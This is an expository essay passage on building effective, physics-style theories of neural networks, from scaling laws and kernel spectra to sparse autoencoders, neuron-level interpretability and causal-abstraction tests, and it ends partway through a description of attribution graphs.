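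Simon and colleagues set seven goals for the finished theory. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the training rule, and it should be mathematical and predictive, so that experiments can prove it wrong. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in a single picture, though not in full detail. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and humble, which means explicit about where it stops working. Physicists likewise require an effective theory to have a known limit of validity. However, none of the seven goals explicitly includes an error estimate, and researchers in the field prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case.

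### Depth divided by width

The theory of neural networks that most resembles Fermi's has a small parameter, a series of corrections and a known limit. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida start from a network of infinite width and add corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. They find that the size of the corrections depends on r = L/n, where L is the number of layers.

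Depth matters because all the neurons in a layer receive the same signals from the layer before. If those signals happen to be strong, the signals from the whole layer tend to be strong too. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, these chance variations average out, and the neurons in a layer are independent. At finite width they don't quite average out, and the resulting dependence between neurons builds up from layer to layer.

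For networks without the nonlinear step, Roberts and Yaida calculate it exactly. Suppose the starting weights are random but scaled so that the average squared signal stays at 1 from layer to layer. The covariance between the squared signals of two neurons in layer ℓ, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is then

(1 + 2/n)^(ℓ−1) − 1 ≈ 2(ℓ − 1)/n

The right-hand side is the first correction to the infinite-width theory, which puts the covariance at zero. With 100 neurons per layer, the two sides compare as follows:

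| Layer | Exact value | First correction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | none |
| 6 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 4% |
| 11 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 9% |
| 51 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 41% |
| 101 | 6.24 | 2.00 | 68% |

A network with 1,000 neurons per layer needs about ten times as many layers to reach the same values. The first correction also depends on the type of neuron. The factor of 2 is for linear neurons. It becomes 5 for ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative, and 2/3 for tanh neurons, a common smooth type. At r = 0.1, the first correction is therefore about 0.2 for linear neurons, 0.5 for ReLU and 0.07 for tanh.

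When r is much larger than 1, signals vary so much between sets of random weights that no effective description exists. Roberts and Yaida also estimate where the useful range ends by finding the depth at which groups of neurons in the last layer share the most information. For a network with ten outputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, their formula gives 16 layers for the zeroing type and 120 for tanh. Residual connections, which carry a copy of each layer's input past the layer, extend the range. If the copy supplies 90% of the signal's variance, the constant for the zeroing type falls from 5 to 0.41, and the estimated depth limit becomes about twelve times as large.

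The theory also covers training. Roberts and Yaida write the trained network's output as a series in the change of the weights. At infinite width they need only the first derivative with respect to the weights, and the version they treat cannot learn features. Including the 1/n correction requires derivatives up to the third, and the resulting theory includes feature learning and depends on the learning algorithm. Most of the book concerns plain layered networks, not the architectures used for language. Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas by experiment but left out the plots because, they say, readers can easily run the checks themselves.

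The result is a probability distribution over the functions that trained networks compute, given the data, the learning algorithm and random starting weights. It predicts average outputs and how much they vary from one training run to the next. It does not identify the internal steps that any one network uses, and two networks can compute the same function by different steps.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws have far fewer variables. They predict a model's loss on new data from its size, the amount of data or the computing power spent on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

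L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is any of those three quantities, L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, and A and α are fitted constants. The exponent α is small in many experiments with language models. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power removes only 11% of the loss above L∞, and halving that excess takes about a million times as much computing power.

A common version treats the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D (words or pieces of words) separately:

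L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) fitted this law to four language models with between 160 million and 1.7 billion weights, using losses recorded during training on up to 50 billion tokens, and then used it to predict losses beyond those measured. Fitting all five constants at once gave results that depended on the initial guess, so the paper first fitted a curve in D for each model and then a curve in N. This dependence suggests caution about reading a physical meaning into any single constant.

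The fits can still be extremely close. In one set of experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), power laws in model size N differed from the measured loss by about 0.0001 on average, and the best exponential curves by nearly three times as much. Power laws in the amount of data D were typically off by 0.0003, a fifth of the error for exponentials. But the constants of the curve in N changed with D, and those of the curve in D changed with N. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. A fitted power law also has no next term that would reduce its error, so by the standard that separates Fermi's theory from the quark model, it is a model and not yet an effective theory.

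In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the scaling exponent for models limited by the amount of data. Their formula needs two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is included. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents of two families of models that they trained on two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. A researcher in the field explains in *thoughts on learning mechanics* that this kind of prediction is a strong test because a single number has to reflect everything about the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Simon and colleagues regard the result as progress but say that no framework can yet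 predict exponents reliably across realistic settings.

Predicting the exponent correctly would still reveal little about any particular network. Cagnetta and colleagues predict it from the text alone, and the same formula works for both families of models, so in these cases the exponent can't be used to tell the two architectures apart, let alone two algorithms.

A law for the overall loss also does not predict how a model performs on a particular kind of input. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) tracks error separately across academic subjects, varieties of English and AI risk behaviours, and finds that scale affects them unevenly. If the error on one variety of English falls with an exponent of 0.10 and the error on another with 0.05, a thousandfold increase in scale halves the first but leaves the second at 71% of its old value, a widening gap that a law fitted to the average would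 not show.

### How a representation forms

Some theories of training describe more of a network's internals. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks that learn to add. Grokking means that a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. In the paper's simplest model, the network assigns each number i a list of values E_i, adds the lists for the two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder that produces the answer.

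Since 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both 5, the decoder's task is easiest if E₁ + E₄ equals E₂ + E₃. The effective theory drops the decoder and keeps only the lists. It replaces the loss with the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over all such pairs of equal sums in the training data, divided by the overall size of the lists so that shrinking them all toward zero doesn't reduce it. With enough of these pairs, this quantity is zero only if the lists are evenly spaced along a line, and the network can then add numbers in combinations that weren't in the training data. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that this happens once the training data include about 40% of the possible sums, and experiments showed a transition at about the same point.

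This is a prediction about internal features, which a scaling law cannot provide. But the network was designed to add the two lists, so researchers did not have to discover that step. In a network whose design leaves the method open, they would have to look inside to learn whether it adds at all.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues accept this limit and propose a division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for features and circuits in trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They doubt that mathematics alone can capture what a network's parts mean, because nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats given the pixels of a photograph. That is why people train networks for such tasks.

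They expect learning mechanics and interpretability to help each other. Learning mechanics could show when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that features are directions in activation space, and could explain why certain circuits form during training. Interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative, gives theorists discoveries to explain. For example, researchers found Fourier transforms in a network trained on clock arithmetic, and this has already prompted mathematical work to explain them.

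*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical online response, takes a harsher view of the limit. It sees "no hope" that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithms of any particular network, and therefore no prospect of using it to audit one. That is too strong for small tasks, since theorists have derived some of the structure that networks learn in clock arithmetic. But such a derivation shows what networks of a certain kind tend to learn, so an auditor would still have to check that the network being audited had learned it.

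The reviewer also finds the practical results thin. The main exception is the transfer of learning rates from small models to large ones, which the reviewer thinks engineers could have worked out by experiment or from a toy model. Simon and colleagues agree on what the theory has delivered but give it more credit, counting the same technique as evidence that partial theories are already useful.

In the comments on the review, a reader argued instead that the gap between sophisticated theory and the largest language models means the missing complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer replied that the learning process matters too, since a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both. The dispute matters in practice for judging a single trained network. If much of what the network does reflects its data, choosing features sensibly depends on knowing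 what structure the data contain, and no one yet has a general theory of that structure.

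## Choosing which variables to keep

The spins in an Ising chain sit in a row, so removing every other spin gives a coarser description. In beta decay, energy provides the order from coarse to fine. A neural network has no equivalent order. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network computing the same function, so "every other neuron" is an arbitrary selection.

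Greenspan and colleagues discuss several quantities that could serve as a scale, as distance or energy does in physics. One candidate for language models is the length of text over which a property stays the same, since a topic or a speaker can last for pages while grammar changes from word to word. In image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, the noise level is a natural scale, because a very noisy picture keeps only its broad shapes. Designers build this ordering into the training of image generators but not of language models, and the candidate scales for a language model need not agree with each other.

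Neural networks also lack a clear definition of nearness. Most interactions in physics are short-range, and physicists choose coarse-graining steps that keep them short-range, because otherwise the coarse description soon links everything to everything else. In a network, two things might count as near if they are neighbouring words, are related in the structure of the language, or draw similar responses from the network. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a bad choice could produce "cryptic or highly nonlocal" descriptions. They also have no rule yet for the rescaling step. Physicists can use units of measurement as a guide, but the quantities in a network have no units.

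Researchers take some encouragement from physics, where many different choices of scale lead to the same large-scale theory. Nobody knows whether different choices of variables for a network would also lead to the same theory, so for now each way of choosing them needs its own justification.

### Cutting off a kernel's spectrum

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how alike two inputs are. The neural tangent kernel does this by multiplying the gradient of the network's output for x by the gradient for x′, weight by weight, and adding up the products. The total indicates how far a training update on x would also move the output for x′.

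Suppose a researcher computes a kernel for four photographs, two of dogs and two of cats. Each photograph scores 1 with itself, 0.9 with the other photograph of the same animal, and 0.1 with the remaining two. These sixteen scores form a matrix. An eigenvector of the matrix is a pattern over the photographs that the matrix simply multiplies by a number. That number is the pattern's eigenvalue, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

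| Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |

Truncating the spectrum means keeping the patterns with large eigenvalues and dropping the others. Here the obvious cut is between the eigenvalues 1.7 and 0.1. Both of the patterns kept give the two dogs the same value and the two cats the same value, so the coarser description distinguishes dogs from cats but not one dog from the other. When a lazy network, which learns no new features, is trained with a squared-error loss, the error on each pattern shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The network therefore learns to separate dogs from cats 17 times as fast as it learns to separate the two dogs.

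The eigenvalues don't depend on what the researcher wants to predict. If the task is to recognise one particular dog, the researcher has just dropped the pattern that matters. In networks that learn features, the kernel also changes during training, so the initial kernel can be a poor guide to the finished network. The researcher can recompute the kernel after training, but the new spectrum may decline smoothly, with no obvious cutoff. Greenspan and colleagues take gaps in the spectra of some networks as a sign that training itself sets a cutoff, though they expect such gaps to reflect only part of the structure in the data.

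### Stiff and sloppy combinations of weights

A researcher can also rank combinations of weights by how strongly the outputs depend on them. The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix. If f is the output and the data contain random noise of variance σ², the entry for weights i and j is

F_ij = (1/σ²) × the average over inputs of (∂f/∂θ_i)(∂f/∂θ_j)

For example, suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the two inputs are nearly equal. They share a common part with variance 1, and a small independent part with variance 0.01 is added to one and subtracted from the other. With σ² = 1, the matrix has an eigenvalue of 2 for changing the weights together and 0.02 for changing them in opposite directions. Raising both weights by 0.1 typically moves the output by 0.2, whereas raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 typically moves it by 0.02. A reduced description could therefore keep the sum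 of the weights and drop their difference.

The physicists James Sethna, Mark Transtrum and Benjamin Machta, with several colleagues, call parameter combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. They found that models with many parameters, in both biology and physics, tend to have eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten, so a few stiff combinations determine most of what the model predicts. In 2013 they connected this finding to renormalisation. One of their examples is a particle that hops along a line, with a separate probability for each length of hop. Someone who watches single hops can measure all the probabilities. After many hops, the particle's likely position depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of the hop length, and all other combinations of the probabilities have become sloppy. The mean and variance are the relevant variables, and they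 can be found by calculation, without guesswork.

For a network trained on squared error, the Fisher matrix and the neural tangent kernel have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor. Truncating either one therefore makes the same cut, described in terms of weights for the Fisher matrix and inputs for the kernel. Both depend on which inputs the researcher uses. If x₁ and x₂ start to differ on new data, the difference between the weights becomes stiff. The mismatch δ in ARC's trained ten-weight network also becomes stiff when the two numbers are nearly equal.

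The matrix also describes only small changes to the weights. In a large network, a stiff combination may mix millions of weights and mean nothing to a reader. Transtrum's remedy is to follow the sloppiest combination until a parameter reaches an extreme, such as zero or infinity, and can be removed. This leaves a simpler model with recognisable parameters, but no one has shown that the method would produce such a model from a large language model.

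### Slow groups and the closure test

Another way to find summary variables is to look for quantities that change slowly. The simplest setting is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The chain below has four states, and each row gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others or staying in the same state.

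| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The chain crosses between the pair {1, 2} and the pair {3, 4} only once in ten steps. Information about which pair it started in fades by a factor of 0.8 per step, more slowly than any other pattern, so a method that groups states by slow dynamics would merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. To apply the method to a network, a researcher must first build a chain, such as a random walk over neurons or inputs that is more likely to step between pairs with a high kernel value. The method works best if the slow patterns fade much more slowly than the rest. In this chain the next slowest patterns fade by a factor of 0.71 per step, so the gap is small.

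A more direct test of a merger is closure, which holds if the merged states predict their own future as well as the full detail would.

1. Call {1, 2} A and {3, 4} B. From state 1, the chance of being in A next is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. From state 2, it is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. States 3 and 4 both lead to B with a chance of 0.9. The letter alone gives the right forecast, so this merger is closed.
2. Now call {1, 3} C and {2, 4} D. From state 1, the chance of being in C next is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, but from state 3 it is only 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The letter C no longer determines the forecast. In the long run the chain spends equal time in all four states, so the best single number is the average, 0.55.

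In a closed description, the chance of each next letter would depend only on the current letter, so someone who sees only the letters could detect the failure from the history. If the chain is in C now and was in C one step earlier, the chance that it will be in C next is 77%. If it was in D one step earlier, the chance is 28%, because it probably moved from 4 to 3 and is about to move back.

A description can be closed without being built from slow groups. For example, a chain that cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order never stays in one state, so it has no slow groups. Merging the odd states into one group and the even states into another still gives a perfectly closed description, because odd and even always alternate, but a search for slow groups would miss it.

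Fernando Rosas, one of Greenspan's co-authors, extended the idea with other colleagues in a 2024 paper, "Software in the natural world". It calls a coarse description informationally closed if knowing all the fine detail would not improve forecasts of the coarse variables beyond what their own past allows. The C and D description fails this test, since knowing the exact state would change the forecast from 77% to either 90% or 20%. The paper also defines computational closure, which compares the smallest machine that predicts the coarse variables with the smallest that predicts the full system. The description is computationally closed if merging states of the full system's machine gives the coarse one. Programmers rely on this kind of closure when they follow a program through its variables and ignore the voltages in the chip.

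These definitions are all-or-nothing, but an effective theory can tolerate a small failure to meet them. If states 1 and 3 had led to C with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, merging them would have caused an error of at most 0.01 in the next forecast, which the researcher could compare with the error budget.

### Belief states in transformers

When a merger is not closed, adding variables can make it closed. An observer who sees the letters C, C can calculate an 82% probability that the chain is in state 1. After D, C, the probability is 11%. The current letter and this probability are closed together, because with the next letter they are enough to calculate the next probability. Researchers call a set of probabilities over hidden states a belief state.

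A language model is in a similar position, since it receives text but not the process that produced it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) defines two histories as belonging to the same canonical state if they give the same probabilities for all future tokens, so a perfect predictor needs to remember only the canonical state. Physicists have found a related link between prediction and relevance. The Fields Institute's *Relevant operators and symmetries through the lens of real-space mutual information*, the abstract of a talk, describes an algorithm that finds the most relevant variables of a physical system by estimating how much information they carry. For systems in statistical physics, these are the same variables that renormalisation ranks as most relevant. In a language model, it is natural to look for variables that carry information about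 the text still to come.

Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent belief states. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from processes with known hidden states, and found that a linear map from the activations recovered the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to processes made of several simulated agents that react to each other. Tracking every combination of hidden states quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. In one set-up, where N agents pass messages in a ring, a joint belief state needs 9^N − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs about each agent need only 8N. For five agents, the totals are 59,048 and 40.

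The transformers kept the beliefs separate. With two agents, a linear map recovered the beliefs about each one almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the activations for one agent's beliefs with those from a different sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new beliefs implied, though this worked only for some processes. For rings of three to five agents, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs.

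Coarse-graining by dropping variables can increase how many numbers are needed to predict the variables that remain. One experiment used a process of two agents whose belief state needs 8 numbers. When one agent's outputs were hidden, predicting the visible outputs took about 22. An observer who sees both agents' outputs knows what each agent has received and can track them separately. When one agent's outputs are hidden, uncertainty about that agent can no longer be separated from uncertainty about the other, so the observer has to track combinations of the two. The number of directions in the trained transformers also rose, from 16 on average to 27.

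All these experiments used small transformers and artificial data for which the researchers knew the right beliefs. For a model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states behind the data, and Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding belief states without that knowledge as the next step. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* adds that the theory of ideal prediction is not enough to predict how a transformer will treat sequences unlike its training data.

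### Dictionary size as a resolution

Most interpretability researchers have instead looked for variables with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can be used without knowing the hidden process. Larger dictionaries give finer features, so the size of the dictionary seems to set the level of detail at which the network is described.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing an SAE's dictionary size leads to a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

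Some features of the larger dictionaries duplicated features in the smaller one, and adding them to the smaller dictionary made its reconstruction of the activations worse. Others, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller dictionary, and adding them tended to improve the reconstruction. In the step from 768 features to 1,536, as many as 657 of the larger dictionary's features were new in this sense. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just a coarser version of the larger one.

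Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Leask and colleagues found that some features in a larger dictionary each resembled several features in a smaller one. This differs from feature splitting, in which a broad feature gives way to several narrow ones, as a change of resolution should produce. For example, one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters. They explain the combined features with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary of nine can hold one feature for every combination, so only one is active at a time. SAE training rewards having fewer active features, so it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", although the combined feature adds no new information.

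To see how common such combinations are, they trained a second SAE on the features of a first, describing 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 smaller pieces, about four per feature. "Einstein" broke down into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others, and the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features. They also came from another SAE trained to favor sparse combinations, so there is no better reason to treat them as atoms than the original features.

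Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. That is compatible with an effective theory, since physicists also choose their resolution. But physicists can derive the coarser Ising chain from the finer one, whereas researchers train each SAE separately, and the features of one may not be a coarse-grained version of another's. Greenspan and colleagues likewise doubt that dictionary size alone is the right scale.

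### The case for a network's own neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless as variables. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find a well-known example of the problem, an image network in which information about cars appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car information from those neurons.

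Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer architectures, and most of the remaining mixtures to the way neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He cautions that the percentages depend on the weakest activation included and on what counts as a single job.

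He also trained versions of an image network that differed in size by a factor of 300. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones different neurons responded to different kinds. If that pattern is general, a network's width sets how fine the distinctions between its learned features are, and researchers would not need a separate way to control this.

Other groups had already found evidence for using neurons as the variables. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost fully, roughly as few as were needed with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured a layer's output, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed together,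 and partly because they used a noisier method of estimating how much each unit contributed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. In late layers, around half of the active features were near-copies of single neurons. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. Making the dictionary thirty times larger therefore added relatively few features that appeared in both runs. This counts against uniqueness, one of Leask and colleagues' three conditions.

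Dictionaries still have an advantage for fine detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that the best dictionary feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. In one model, three neurons that each had several meanings were active for the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into features that meant only "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure, however, how much the model itself uses such features.

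In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its effect is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

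The next question is how many neurons a description would have to keep. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some groups of its neurons. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in those groups, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A group of researchers posting as inneratom-ai replied in late November with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). For each of 23 models, they counted the neurons it had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

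| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 38% to 22%. inneratom-ai have not yet tested the 90% figure, though they plan to. Their results are compatible with it, because neurons can be easy to interpret individually and still be far too numerous to describe briefly. The kept neurons also differ from token to token, and finding the strongest ones requires computing the others. Fermi's theory, by contrast, uses the same four particles and one constant for every decay.

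In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how the neuron results would hold up on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to defeat its safety training. A neuron that a researcher drops because it is weak on ordinary text might be strong on these inputs, and an average rise in loss of 2.9% on ordinary text can't rule that out.

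## Testing whether the description matches the network's inner workings

A description can predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Suppose two networks each add three digits, a, b and c. Network AB puts a + b in one neuron and c in another, then adds the two values. Network BC puts b + c in one neuron and a in the other, then adds those. "Add a and b, then add c" predicts the outputs of both networks, but it describes the steps of Network AB only.

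Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer also closely match the network's own. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions. It must be about the model itself, not the prompts, tools and other software around it in a product. It must refer to real parts of the model. It must trace causes from input to output without unexplained gaps. And it must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong.

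A scaling law fails the four conditions because it is a general regularity, not a chain of causes. "This neuron is there to detect cars" fails because it gives a purpose. Fermi's theory of beta decay might also fail, since it leaves out the W boson and so has a gap in its chain of causes. But the conditions don't require an error estimate or limit the length of an explanation, so a complete trace of a network's arithmetic seems to meet them. An account of a network could therefore satisfy the physicist's standard without satisfying the mechanistic one, or the reverse.

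Researchers disagree about what counts as a real part of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the parts to be features more often than neurons, and compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists have to posit and then discover. But a neuron is certainly part of the network, whereas a feature from a sparse autoencoder comes from a second network. In Part 2 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons, which need no extra training, steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

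### Causal abstraction

Researchers test claims about a network's internal steps by comparing interventions on the network with interventions on a simple algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

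The algorithm for the adding networks has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c. The hypothesis is that a particular neuron in network AB holds S.

1. Run the network on 6, 3, 4. The neuron holds 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, where the neuron holds 3, and replace this 3 with the 9 from the other run. The second neuron still holds c = 3, so the network outputs 12.
3. Run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 and set S to 9. It also outputs 12, so the network passes.

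In network BC, the neuron that supposedly holds S contains 3 + 4 = 7 when the inputs are 6, 3, 4. Moving this 7 into the run on 1, 2, 3, where the other neuron holds 1, gives an output of 8. The algorithm still predicts 12, so the hypothesis is wrong for this network.

Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy. For network AB it is 100%. If the second run's inputs are a′, b′ and c′, network BC outputs a + b′ + c′ after a swap, while the algorithm gives a′ + b′ + c. These are equal only if c − a is the same in both runs. Two random digits differ by d with probability (10 − |d|)/100, so network BC's accuracy is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, which is 6.7%, even though both networks are always right without interventions.

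*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an accuracy of 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate abstraction. In practice, researchers try only a random sample of swaps. The accuracy is also an average, so it can hide where a description fails. If the neuron in network AB could not go above 15, the description would always be wrong for the 6 of the 100 possible pairs of digits that add up to more than 15, but the accuracy would still be 94%.

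A network may also spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds 0.8S − 0.6c and another holds 0.6S + 0.8c. Neither equals S, but 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second does. A researcher can convert the two activations into S and c, swap S, and convert back. This conversion is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search finds such maps by gradient descent, and researchers have already applied it to large language models (Asiaee 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*).

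Causal abstraction is a form of coarse-graining. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, breaks the standard version into three operations: removing variables, merging variables, and merging the values of a variable. Decimation in the Ising chain similarly removes variables.

### Other tests by intervention

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing, which replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. Replacing its activation with the one from a different even input should leave the output unchanged. Likewise, if a neuron holds a + b, we can replace its value for the inputs 1, 2, 3 with its value for 0, 3, 7. The output stays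 at 6 in network AB but changes to 11 in network BC.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction. One reason is that an overly detailed hypothesis can pass. Under the hypothesis that the neuron in network AB records a and b separately, scrubbing would only replace its value with one from a run with the same a and b, so the output would never change. Scrubbing also takes a lot of computation for complicated hypotheses. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that the number of paths through a branching computation grows exponentially, and each path needs part of a run of the network.

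Two further tests concern which parts belong in a circuit. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing superfluous. Suppose a network computes a + b in each of two neurons and adds the larger of the two values to c. A circuit with only one of these neurons reproduces every output, but it is incomplete. Deleting that neuron breaks the circuit but not the full network, which still has the other copy. Adding the second copy makes the circuit complete, and also adding an idle neuron would make it non-minimal.

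The effect of even a simple deletion is easy to misread. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines deletions of single attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words, in GPT-2 Small. If the model already does as badly as it can on a task, deleting a head cannot lower its accuracy, whatever the head does. If deleting a random head from the same layer lowers accuracy just as much, the drop is not evidence that the chosen head is special. The paper recommends checking that the code removes what was intended, using a measure that has room to fall, and comparing the chosen head with matched heads on data that was not used to pick it.

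### Attribution graphs in a large language model

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced computations step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it. It works as follows:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the model's neuron layers with sparse features. In this version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.
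2. Put these features in place of the neurons, which gives a "replacement model".
3. For one chosen prompt, add correction terms for whatever the features get wrong, and copy the attention patterns (which words each head reads from) from the original model. The output now matches exactly.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph. Cut the weak parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
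5. Group similar features by hand, then test the resulting hypothesis by intervening on the original model.

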